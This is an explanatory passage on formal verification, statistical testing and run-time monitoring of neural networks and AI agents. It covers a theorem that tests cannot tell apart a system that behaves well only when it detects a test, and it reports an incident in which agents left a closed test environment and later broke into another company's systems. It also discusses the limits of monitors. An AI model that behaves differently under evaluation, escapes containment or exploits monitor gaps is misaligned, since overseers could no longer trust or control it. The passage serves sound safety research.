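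## Does the limit apply to neural networks and the agents built on them?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from its parameters, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Running a network is ordinary arithmetic, so the theorems about programs apply to it. Whether they limit what can be verified about it depends on what can grow without bound. An image classifier takes a fixed number of steps and uses a fixed amount of memory, but must handle an enormous range of inputs. An agent that works on a computer for weeks may have no preset limit on its steps, inputs or memory.

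### Networks without loops

The simplest networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up the values from the previous layer, weighted by the parameters, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A pass through such a network contains no loops, so it always halts after a number of steps that depends only on the network's size. We can therefore answer any question about the output for one input by running the network.

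The difficult questions are about every input in some range. Suppose we want to know whether a classifier would still recognise a picture of a cat if each colour value changed by at most one level. A small picture with 3,072 colour values has up to 3^3,072 such variants, a number with 1,466 digits and far too many to test. If the inputs can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many variants.

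The question is still decidable. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the output is a linear function of the input, and standard algorithms can find its largest and smallest values. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n combinations of on and off, so a program can check them all. A question about all inputs can be undecidable even for programs that always return an answer, as we saw earlier, but those programs work longer on larger inputs, while a network of this kind does the same amount of work on every input.

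### Covering every input at once

Consider a network with two neurons, a and b, whose input x lies between −2 and 2:

```
a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x − 1)
y = a − 2b
```

We want to prove that the output y never exceeds 1. Two neurons give four cases:

- if x is below 0, both are off and y = 0;
- if x is between 0 and 1, only a is on and y = x;
- if x is above 1, both are on and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x;
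- b can never be on while a is off, because x would have to be both above 1 and below 0.

So y is at most 1. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2^300, far too many to check one by one.

Bound propagation avoids most of this work by computing limits for each neuron, layer by layer. Using intervals, a lies in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1], so y is at most 2. This is too weak, because it ignores the fact that a is 2 only when b is 1. We get a better bound by using straight lines that depend on x. For x between −2 and 2, a is never above x/2 + 1 and b is never below (x − 1)/4. Therefore

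y ≤ x/2 + 1 − 2(x − 1)/4 = 3/2,

which is closer but still not enough.

Branch and bound now splits the problem on one neuron and computes new bounds for each part. If a is off, x is at most 0, so b is off too and y = 0. If a is on, then a = x, and since b is never below (x − 1)/2, y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This completes the proof without splitting on b. On a larger network, a tool keeps splitting any part whose bounds are too weak, and stops if it finds an input that violates the claim. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual contest work this way. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also searches for the best slopes for the lines, which we chose by hand, and uses graphics processors for speed.

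Another approach gives the case split to a general-purpose solver. If z = ReLU(x) and x lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, four inequalities describe the neuron:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

Here δ is 0 or 1. The inequalities force z = x if δ = 1 and z = 0 if δ = 0. The solver then looks for values of x and of every δ that violate the claim. Some tools combine the two approaches. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes one, RefineZono, that uses precise but slow methods for the bounds in the first layers and faster ones in deeper layers. If the bounds don't settle whether the claim holds, they can still narrow an exact solver's search.

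### Why some small networks are hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. More precisely, the NP-complete question is whether some input violates the property. A violating input is a certificate because we can check it by running the network.

To see why the question is hard, we can translate logical formulas into networks. Take a formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", all of which must be true. Deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. We give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true. For the clause above, we add the neuron

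ReLU(r − p − q),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, the second output adds up

ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(p − ½)

for every variable. This expression is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A polynomial-time method for verifying networks would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most specialists consider impossible.

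NP-completeness describes the worst case. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode formulas of this kind, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all 100.

### What tools could verify in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on five of the benchmarks.

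| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Right advice throughout a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region of inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same class after small changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Same class after changes to between 1 and 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
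| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after changes of at most 1/255 per value | 123 of 200 |

Verification has become much faster. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, individual problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all the VGGNet16 problems. When an image is allowed to change only slightly, most ReLUs may stay on or stay off for every permitted change, which leaves few that the verifier must split into cases. One benchmark makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its neurons can be either on or off, without changing its output for any input.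 Transformers also contain operations more complicated than ReLU, so bounds on their outputs are harder to compute.

A tool called ACT reported that the property held in all 200 vision transformer problems. No other tool found a counterexample, but that is weak evidence that ACT was right, because the designers had already removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT also received penalties on ten problems elsewhere in the competition. VNN-COMP requires a counterexample when a tool claims that a property is false, but does not require a proof when it claims that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Proofs would be especially useful for tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The judges recorded no errors for Vibecheck, however.

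These proofs also depend on how the computer does arithmetic. Many of the algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while a running network rounds its results. For an input close to the boundary between two classes, rounding can change which class the network outputs. Hoare gave the same warning about overflow in 1969.

Language models are much larger than any of these networks. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGGNet16. Kimi K2, released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The sentence classifiers in the table use a language model, but only to convert each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers a small network that takes 30 of these numbers as input, and it does not show that every rewording of a sentence produces numbers within the verified region.

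### Adding a loop

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, using each item to update a list of numbers called its hidden state. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such networks can simulate any Turing machine if they compute with exact fractions and can keep running after their input ends. The halting problem for these networks is therefore undecidable.

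The network does not need an endless supply of neurons, because a single number can store any amount of tape. Suppose we record the symbols to the left of the head as decimal digits, nearest first, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The symbols 1, 0, 1 then become q = 0.313. A few neurons can work with this number:

- ReLU(10q − 2) − ReLU(10q − 3) reads the first symbol, here 1;
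- 10q − 3 removes that symbol, leaving 0.13;
- q/10 + 0.3 puts another 1 in front, giving 0.3313.

A second number stores the symbols to the right of the head. Moving the head removes a symbol from one number and adds a symbol to the other.

The method requires unlimited precision, because each extra square of tape needs another digit, and a 64-bit number can hold fewer than 20 digits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network whose hidden state is D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. Questions about it are decidable, as they are for any machine with fixed memory. But even a network with 1,000 numbers of 16 bits has 2^16,000 states, too many to list.

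### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and processes all of them in each layer. A pass over n tokens takes a number of steps that we can calculate from n, so it always halts. Unlike an image classifier, a transformer in theory accepts inputs of any length. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports little research so far on verifying transformers.

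A transformer can compute only a limited range of things in a single pass. Theorists often study unique hard attention, in which each position receives information only from the one position with the highest score. A transformer of this kind cannot determine whether a text of arbitrary length contains an even number of 1s, although an automaton with two states can. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) identifies the patterns that these transformers can recognise, which are only some of the patterns that finite automata can recognise. Some transformers with the softer attention used in real models can in principle determine whether the number of 1s is even, but earlier experiments failed to train one to do it.

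Even such a weak device is hard to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer with unique hard attention accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a machine can solve with memory exponential in the length of the input. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts, for example a model and a compressed version of it, is equally hard. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for either problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

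The proof uses transformers to check records of computations. Suppose a Turing machine works on a tape of 2^N squares. We can write its whole run as a text that lists the configurations in order and labels every square with an N-digit binary number. Attention can find the square with the same number in the previous configuration, so a fairly small transformer can check that each configuration follows from the one before. It accepts only correct records of runs that end in success. Deciding whether it accepts any text at all therefore means deciding whether the machine succeeds. The shortest accepted text can be extremely long, because these transformers can count up to 2^(2^N), which has 309 digits when N is 10.

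The problem is still decidable, because every such transformer has an equivalent finite automaton, at most doubly exponentially larger. The hardness result holds even if the transformer uses only whole numbers of a fixed size, so it doesn't depend on unlimited precision, but it does depend on texts of unlimited length. If we limit the text to n tokens, with n written in unary, a single pass of the transformer can check any proposed text, so the question belongs to NP. Testing every text is still impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of one million tokens allow 10^5,000,000 texts of the maximum length.

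### Rereading its own output

A language model produces text one token at a time, running a pass over the text so far to add each token. If this can continue without limit, the text can serve as a Turing machine's tape. *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic, 2021) proved that a transformer used this way can simulate any Turing machine. Each new token records the machine's state, the symbol it just wrote and the direction of its move. To take the next step, the transformer works out the head's position from all the recorded moves, then uses attention to find the last symbol written on that square.

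Their construction assumes exact arithmetic. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later showed, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, that a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough. They also found that which problems a transformer can solve depends on how many tokens it may write. Under their assumptions, a transformer that may write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

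So no program can decide, for every transformer of this kind and every prompt, whether the transformer will ever stop generating text. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that applies the same distinction to alignment, the goal of making AI systems act as people intend. Checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for networks without loops and undecidable for architectures that can simulate any Turing machine. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easier to verify.

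A real language model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. If it discards the oldest tokens when the window is full and always picks the most likely next token, it has finitely many configurations and must eventually stop or repeat one. The Turing-machine results therefore do not describe a model limited to a fixed window. They become relevant again when the model can store information outside the window.

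### When the environment supplies the memory

In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) study agents that have no memory of their own. Each agent is a ReLU network that receives the state of its environment, a list of real numbers, and outputs an action. The environment then changes to one of finitely many possible next states, and the cycle repeats. Each possible next state is a piecewise-linear function of the current state and the action, like the function a ReLU network computes.

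Akintunde and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every such system, whether it will always eventually reach a given kind of state. The proof reduces the halting problem to this question, storing a Turing machine's tape in two real numbers. The environment can simulate the machine while the agent does nothing, or the agent can compute each step while the environment only stores the result. A network that always halts after one pass can therefore be part of a system whose behaviour is undecidable.

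If the question covers only the first k steps, it becomes decidable, even though there may be infinitely many starting states. The tool uses a form of bounded model checking that chooses 0 or 1 for every ReLU at each step. This can take a lot of computation, because an environment with three possible responses at each step has about 3.5 billion paths after 20 steps. In general, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Akintunde and colleagues therefore also check paths in parallel and report the first violation they find. They tested this method on a simplified aircraft collision avoidance task.

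Despite the undecidability result, we can still prove that particular agents are safe forever by using an invariant, as with any other program. Network verifiers can check a proposed invariant, and one VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, tests them on this in simulated control tasks. Each problem combines the control policy, the system's dynamics and a second network that describes a proposed set of safe states. The verifier tries to prove that every state in this set meets the safety requirement and that no step leads out of the set. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the systems had between two and six state variables.

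Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, uses a measure that must fall as the system moves towards a stable state, much as a ranking function falls during a loop. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of the benchmark's problems, which concern a simulated drone. These problems model the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate its equations of motion, so a proof applies to the drone itself only as far as the imitation is accurate.

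### Agents that use computers

In an agent built on a language model, software usually runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A developer can limit the number of tokens or commands per session, which guarantees that each session ends. But if the software keeps files between sessions, the agent can save its progress and continue in the next one, so the work as a whole may have no fixed limit.

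Suppose a user asks an agent to run a program M on an input w, continue in new sessions as long as necessary, and delete a file if M ever halts. If the agent follows these instructions correctly and always has enough storage, it behaves like the file-deleting programs discussed earlier, so no checker can predict for every such request whether the agent will delete the file. The model's size and design don't matter, because M does the difficult part of the computation.

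Which theoretical model is appropriate depends on the claim we want to verify.

| Claim | Suitable model | Can a program settle it in general? |
|---|---|---|
| This reply to this prompt contains no delete command | A single run with fixed random choices | Yes, by running it |
| No prompt that fits in the window produces a reply with a delete command | A fixed network with a limited reply and finitely many inputs | Yes in principle, but there are too many prompts to test |
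| The agent deletes nothing in its first 50 actions | An agent and its environment over 50 steps | Yes, if we can describe the environment in a suitable form |
| The agent never deletes anything, using m bits of storage and no outside input | A machine with 2^m configurations | Yes in principle, but m is far too large in practice |
| The agent never deletes anything, and its storage can grow | A Turing machine | No |

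No agent has infinite storage, but a Turing machine also uses only finitely many squares of its tape at any moment. Its tape is unlimited only in that nobody sets a limit in advance on how much the machine may use. The last row of the table is therefore a reasonable model for an agent whose owner buys more storage whenever the agent runs out. If the owner sets a firm limit, the row above is more accurate, provided the agent receives no outside input.

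Most useful agents receive outside input, such as web pages and messages from people. To prove anything about them, we have to describe what this input could be. Akintunde and colleagues do so by listing the possible next states of the environment, and their proofs cover only those states. For an agent that reads email, the description would have to allow for any message someone might send.

Saved files cause a similar problem for the 50-action claim. If we prove that an agent with an empty notes file deletes nothing in its first 50 actions, the proof does not cover the next session, which starts with whatever the agent has written. We could try to prove the claim for every possible notes file, but it may be false, because some notes could contain instructions to delete things. We would then need an invariant that rules out such instructions, which means a condition that the empty file meets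 and each session preserves. If we could also prove that the agent deletes nothing in any session that starts with notes meeting this condition, a proof about 50 actions would cover any number of sessions.

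## What do finite tests and run-time monitoring establish about a learned system?

Nobody can yet prove such claims about a large language model or an agent built on one, so developers rely mainly on tests. Each trial is a bounded simulation of the system on one input, with one set of random choices. If every trial passes, we know only that those runs were fine, and any wider conclusion has to come from statistics.

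### What 10,000 passes support

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n,

a result that statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding no failures. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what we believed before the test.

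A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 still allows about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 99 percent chance of passing all 10,000 trials, but would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. We would need three billion trials without a failure to bound the expected number of failures in a billion uses at one. Großmann gives this accumulation of rare failures as one of his reasons for doubting that general guarantees of alignment are available.

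The calculation assumes independent trials. If a test has 100 questions, each worded 100 ways, and the wording does not affect whether the system fails, the test amounts to 100 trials and the bound is 3 percent. The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every failure. A grader that misses half of them doubles the bound, to 6 in 10,000. Language models often do this grading, and *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites research suggesting that they may score answers unreliably on tasks they cannot solve themselves.

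### When use differs from the test

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for uses that resemble the trials, and actual runs often differ from trials in length. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test runs of 50 actions each without a failure. If every action carries the same risk, these 500,000 actions put an upper bound of 6 in a million on that risk, so a run of 10,000 actions could still have a nearly 6 percent chance of failing.

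The risk may also rise during a run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

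New inputs and tools cause similar problems. Users write requests that nobody sampled, and someone who finds a request that causes a failure can submit it repeatedly, however rare it was in the test. If developers test an agent that can only read files and later let it delete them, the earlier tests don't measure how often it will delete the wrong file. Signs of a test can also change a model's behaviour. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

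### Systems that a test cannot tell apart

Santos-Grueiro gives conditions under which more testing of the same kind would not help at all. He represents a system by a hypothesis θ about how it would behave in every possible interaction. Given the interaction so far, θ determines the probability of each next action. These probabilities may also depend on a signal z, which is any information available to the system that correlates with whether it is in a test, such as a typical question format. His theorem makes three assumptions:

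- the evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions;
- the possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on z;
- two possible systems, θ and θ′, behave identically in every interaction the test can produce, but differently in some others.

The test therefore cannot distinguish θ from θ′, even if θ obeys a norm everywhere and θ′ obeys it only during tests. The probability of any test record depends on the evaluator's choices, the signal and the system's responses. The first two have the same probabilities for both systems, and by the third assumption so do the responses. Each possible record is thus as likely under θ as under θ′, so no way of interpreting the results can do better than guessing.

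The proof is short because the third assumption nearly implies the conclusion by itself. The proof doesn't need the signal, since two systems that ignore it but differ on an untested input are just as hard to tell apart. The signal makes the third assumption more plausible, because a system that responds to signs of a test could pass every trial and still behave differently in ordinary use. The system need not intend to deceive, since it may have come to depend on some feature that all the test inputs share. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, and he accepts that tests can find failures and bound how often they occur under test conditions.

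He illustrates the problem with an agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava tiles. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails mark the safe bridge, but in actual use they appear only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A fragile agent navigates by the guardrails and fails without them, and a third agent takes a risky shortcut whenever it finds few guardrails. All three can pass every test. By the rule of three, 1,000 passes would bound the failure rate at 0.3 percent, but only for layouts with guardrails.

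More realistic tests help, and Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on how much. Let I be the mutual information, calculated with natural logarithms, between everything the system observes and whether it is in a test or in use. I measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. For any kind of action, the probabilities in the two settings differ by at most √(2I). If the observations reveal nothing, I is 0 and the system behaves the same way in both settings. If I is 0.005, the probabilities may differ by up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 in 10,000, I must be at most 0.000000005. The bound is therefore useful for common failures, but for rare ones the test would have to be almost indistinguishable from real use.

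### Missing information and undecidability

Santos-Grueiro's theorem is about a lack of information. Suppose a program deletes a file only when its input is 7,305,118. Random tests will probably miss that input, but anyone who reads the code will find it.

Undecidability remains even when we can read all the code. The Goldbach program, for example, is hard to judge even though all of its code is visible. Pérez-Acle makes the same point with a gatekeeper who knows the rule, may read the program and may take unlimited time. The limits of computation, rather than missing information, prevent the gatekeeper from reaching a verdict on every program.

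Either limit can occur without the other. A question about a network with a fixed context window is decidable, but a tester who sees only a few of its outputs may lack the information to answer it. Developers have their model's parameters and so, in principle, all the information about how it responds to any input, but in practice they cannot extract most of it. Santos-Grueiro thinks evidence from inside a model might distinguish systems that behave alike in tests, but nobody has established which internal features would reliably indicate good behaviour outside those tests.

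### From "will it ever?" to "is it about to?"

We can sometimes prevent a violation without predicting it. A run-time monitor checks each step of a program before the step takes effect:

```
repeat:
    find p's next step
    if it would delete the file, stop
    otherwise carry it out
```

The monitored version of any program p never deletes the file. The invariant is that p has not deleted the file, and no step that the monitor permits can change this. The proof works even for the Goldbach program, although nobody knows whether the monitor would ever have to stop it. This is consistent with the halting theorem because the monitor replaces p with a safe program instead of deciding whether p is safe. The safe program behaves exactly like p if p would never have deleted the file.

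In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who had helped to define safety and liveness, proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor that stops a run has seen only its beginning, so to avoid stopping an acceptable run, it must wait until no continuation could be acceptable. It can therefore stop every unacceptable run only if each one has a beginning that no continuation could make acceptable. This condition defines a safety property.

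Monitors still cannot enforce some safety properties. Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Schneider refined the result in 2006 to account for the fact that a monitor is itself a program. It must be able to compute that the next step would cause a violation, and it must have a response that does not itself break the rule. Suppose a log must never go an hour without a new entry. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce this rule, because the hour would still pass without an entry, but a monitor that can write an entry itself could. They also showed that tools that rewrite a program before it runs can enforce some policies that no monitor can.

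Monitors cannot enforce liveness properties, which no finite observation can refute. If every request must eventually receive a reply, stopping the program while a request is waiting only guarantees a violation. Adding a deadline, such as a reply within 30 seconds, turns this requirement into a safety property. A monitor could then meet the deadline by sending an error message, though users might not find that useful. Confidentiality is difficult to enforce for a different reason, because it depends on comparing two runs and a monitor observes only one. We can enforce a stricter rule, such as "publish nothing after reading the secret", but it also blocks harmless publications.

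The timing of a check matters when harm is irreversible. Großmann explains that some monitors check actions before execution, others review them afterwards, and others compromise between the two. A later review may be enough if someone can restore a damaged file from a backup, but it is too late to withdraw a message once people have read it. Sometimes the last chance to intervene comes well before the harm. For example, if an email triggers a payment that nobody can cancel, the monitor has to block the email.

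A monitor also protects only against events that its rule describes and that it can recognise. A delete command is easy to recognise, but harm is harder because no single command corresponds to it. If an agent tries to run a program it has written, predicting whether that program will eventually delete something is the original undecidable question. The monitor can avoid having to predict this by checking the new program's steps as they run. It may also need to keep a record of earlier steps, because an action that is harmless by itself can be harmful as part of a sequence.

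### Monitors that may be wrong

OpenAI's monitors for long-running agents review the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. To test them, the company replayed a small set of earlier cases in which a model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is limited because the company already knew about these failures, and a model does not always repeat its actions in a replay.

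During training, OpenAI uses a monitoring system that mainly detects problems after they begin. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, or they must pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation used to run the monitored models.

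Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test of this system on recorded activity from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and later broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the test, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was too late to enforce the rule "never leave the environment", but it would have given staff time to prevent the break-in.

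Schneider's theorem describes what an ideal monitor could enforce, but a learned classifier used as a monitor makes mistakes. If it catches all of 300 independent staged violations, the rule of three lets us bound its miss rate at 1 percent, provided real violations resemble the staged ones. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it produces a million false alarms in a billion harmless actions.

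### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Ordinary sampling will almost never find a failure that occurs once in a billion uses. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied whether the structure of small transformers could help with low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model's output has some property when its inputs come from an exactly specified distribution.

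One of their approaches, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. Suppose an input consists of 30 fair coin flips and the system fails only if all 30 are heads, which has a chance of about 1 in a billion. If we sample with a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, about 4.2 percent of the samples fail. Each failure is (0.5/0.9)^30 times as likely with a fair coin, so we give it that weight. With 10,000 samples we expect about 424 failures, enough to estimate the true probability within a few percent. But if the system also fails on some very different inputs, this sampling may never reach them, and the estimate will be too low.

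The other approach fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolates to values too extreme to appear in the sample. Importance sampling worked better, but both beat ordinary sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a series of more common stages and multiplying their probabilities. For example, if each of nine stages has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous stage has occurred, the event has a probability of 1 in a billion. The paper also finds that an earlier method based on extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because it treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Errors in these estimates can waste a tester's effort or, when the estimate is too low,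 hide real failures.

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to avoid running the model on sampled inputs. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes cumulant propagation, which passes an approximate probability distribution through a network layer by layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, beginning with its mean and variance. If the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. We can combine such numbers across neurons to approximate the inputs of the next layer. Unlike the bound propagation used by network verifiers, this method gives estimates without a guarantee.

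*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports better estimates than sampling for randomly initialised ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The advantage held across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and was even greater for rare outputs. The wider aim is what Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* calls the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that uses the system's structure can estimate it at least as well.

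Trained networks are much harder than random ones, which have not learned anything. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, whereas language models have billions. The organisation says that matching sampling on most of the larger models in the collection, including one with 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the specified distribution of inputs, and someone would still have to define the failure precisely enough for a program to recognise it.

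### Safety cases

Since none of these methods is enough alone, developers have begun to combine them in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, a tool long used in safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The AI developer Anthropic published outlines of such arguments in 2024. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and proposed that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

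In its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

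The proposed evidence includes tests of alignment, containment and live monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the proposed guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that would block further training, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that they would be a large improvement if fully implemented, but doubted that even all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

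OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company also trained its frontier models without live internet access and used several layers of protection, so that if one failed, another might prevent the harm.

How much a run-time monitor adds to testing depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose 10,000 trials without a violation bound the rate of attempted violations at 3 in 10,000, and a monitor's record bounds its miss rate at 1 in 100. If the monitor is no more likely to miss violations in use than in its own test, we can multiply these rates to get a bound of 3 undetected violations per million uses, or 3,000 per billion, with at least 90 percent confidence that both original bounds hold. But the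 violations that testers fail to anticipate may also be the ones the monitor fails to detect. In the worst case it misses all of them, and the bound rises to 300,000 per billion.

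## Does undecidability rule out guarantees that an AI system is safe?

Tests and monitors can only bound the probability of harm, so a developer might hope to replace them with a proof that a system will never cause harm. Several researchers argue from the halting problem that nobody will ever have such a proof for a sufficiently capable AI system. Their critics accept the undecidability theorems but reply that these rule out only a checker that works for all programs, and that no developer needs one.

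### The containment argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known argument that undecidability rules out such guarantees. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superintelligence" for an AI that is smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In the paper's model, such a machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the result. To contain the machine, we would need a procedure Control(R, D) that blocks a run if it would harm humans and allows it otherwise. Control needs another procedure, Harm(R, D), to predict whether the run would do harm.

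Their proof that Harm cannot exist is the reduction we used for file deletion, with a harmful operation in place of the deletion:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine can run, and that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. A superintelligence could then run any program on any input, and they conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

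A 2026 article, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also starts from Gödel's and Turing's theorems and concludes that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But we can often prove one fact about a program whose behaviour we otherwise can't predict. Few people could predict the next move of a strong chess program, but a short routine that rejects illegal moves guarantees that it will be legal.

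### From all programs to one program

The theorem shows that no checker is right about every program. But for any single program and input, some checker is right, as we saw in the first section. People have also proved important facts about individual programs, such as the seL4 kernel.

The assumption about universal machines does not close this gap. HaltHarm is a single program, and no checker can decide, for every T and I, whether it will do harm. But we already know that HaltHarm is unsafe, because it harms people whenever T is a program that stops at once. A developer who knows this doesn't need the full list of inputs on which HaltHarm is dangerous, which no checker can work out.

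Unlike HaltHarm, a universal machine may be unable to delete files. Suppose a program runs whatever code it receives in an interpreter with no outside effects, and then shows the result on a screen. It can compute anything that HaltHarm can, but it never carries out a deletion. The argument also requires more than a harmful operation in R's language, since a program may never use it. R must actually carry out that operation when it comes at the end of an arbitrary computation. This is an assumption about what the machine may do, which designers can partly control.

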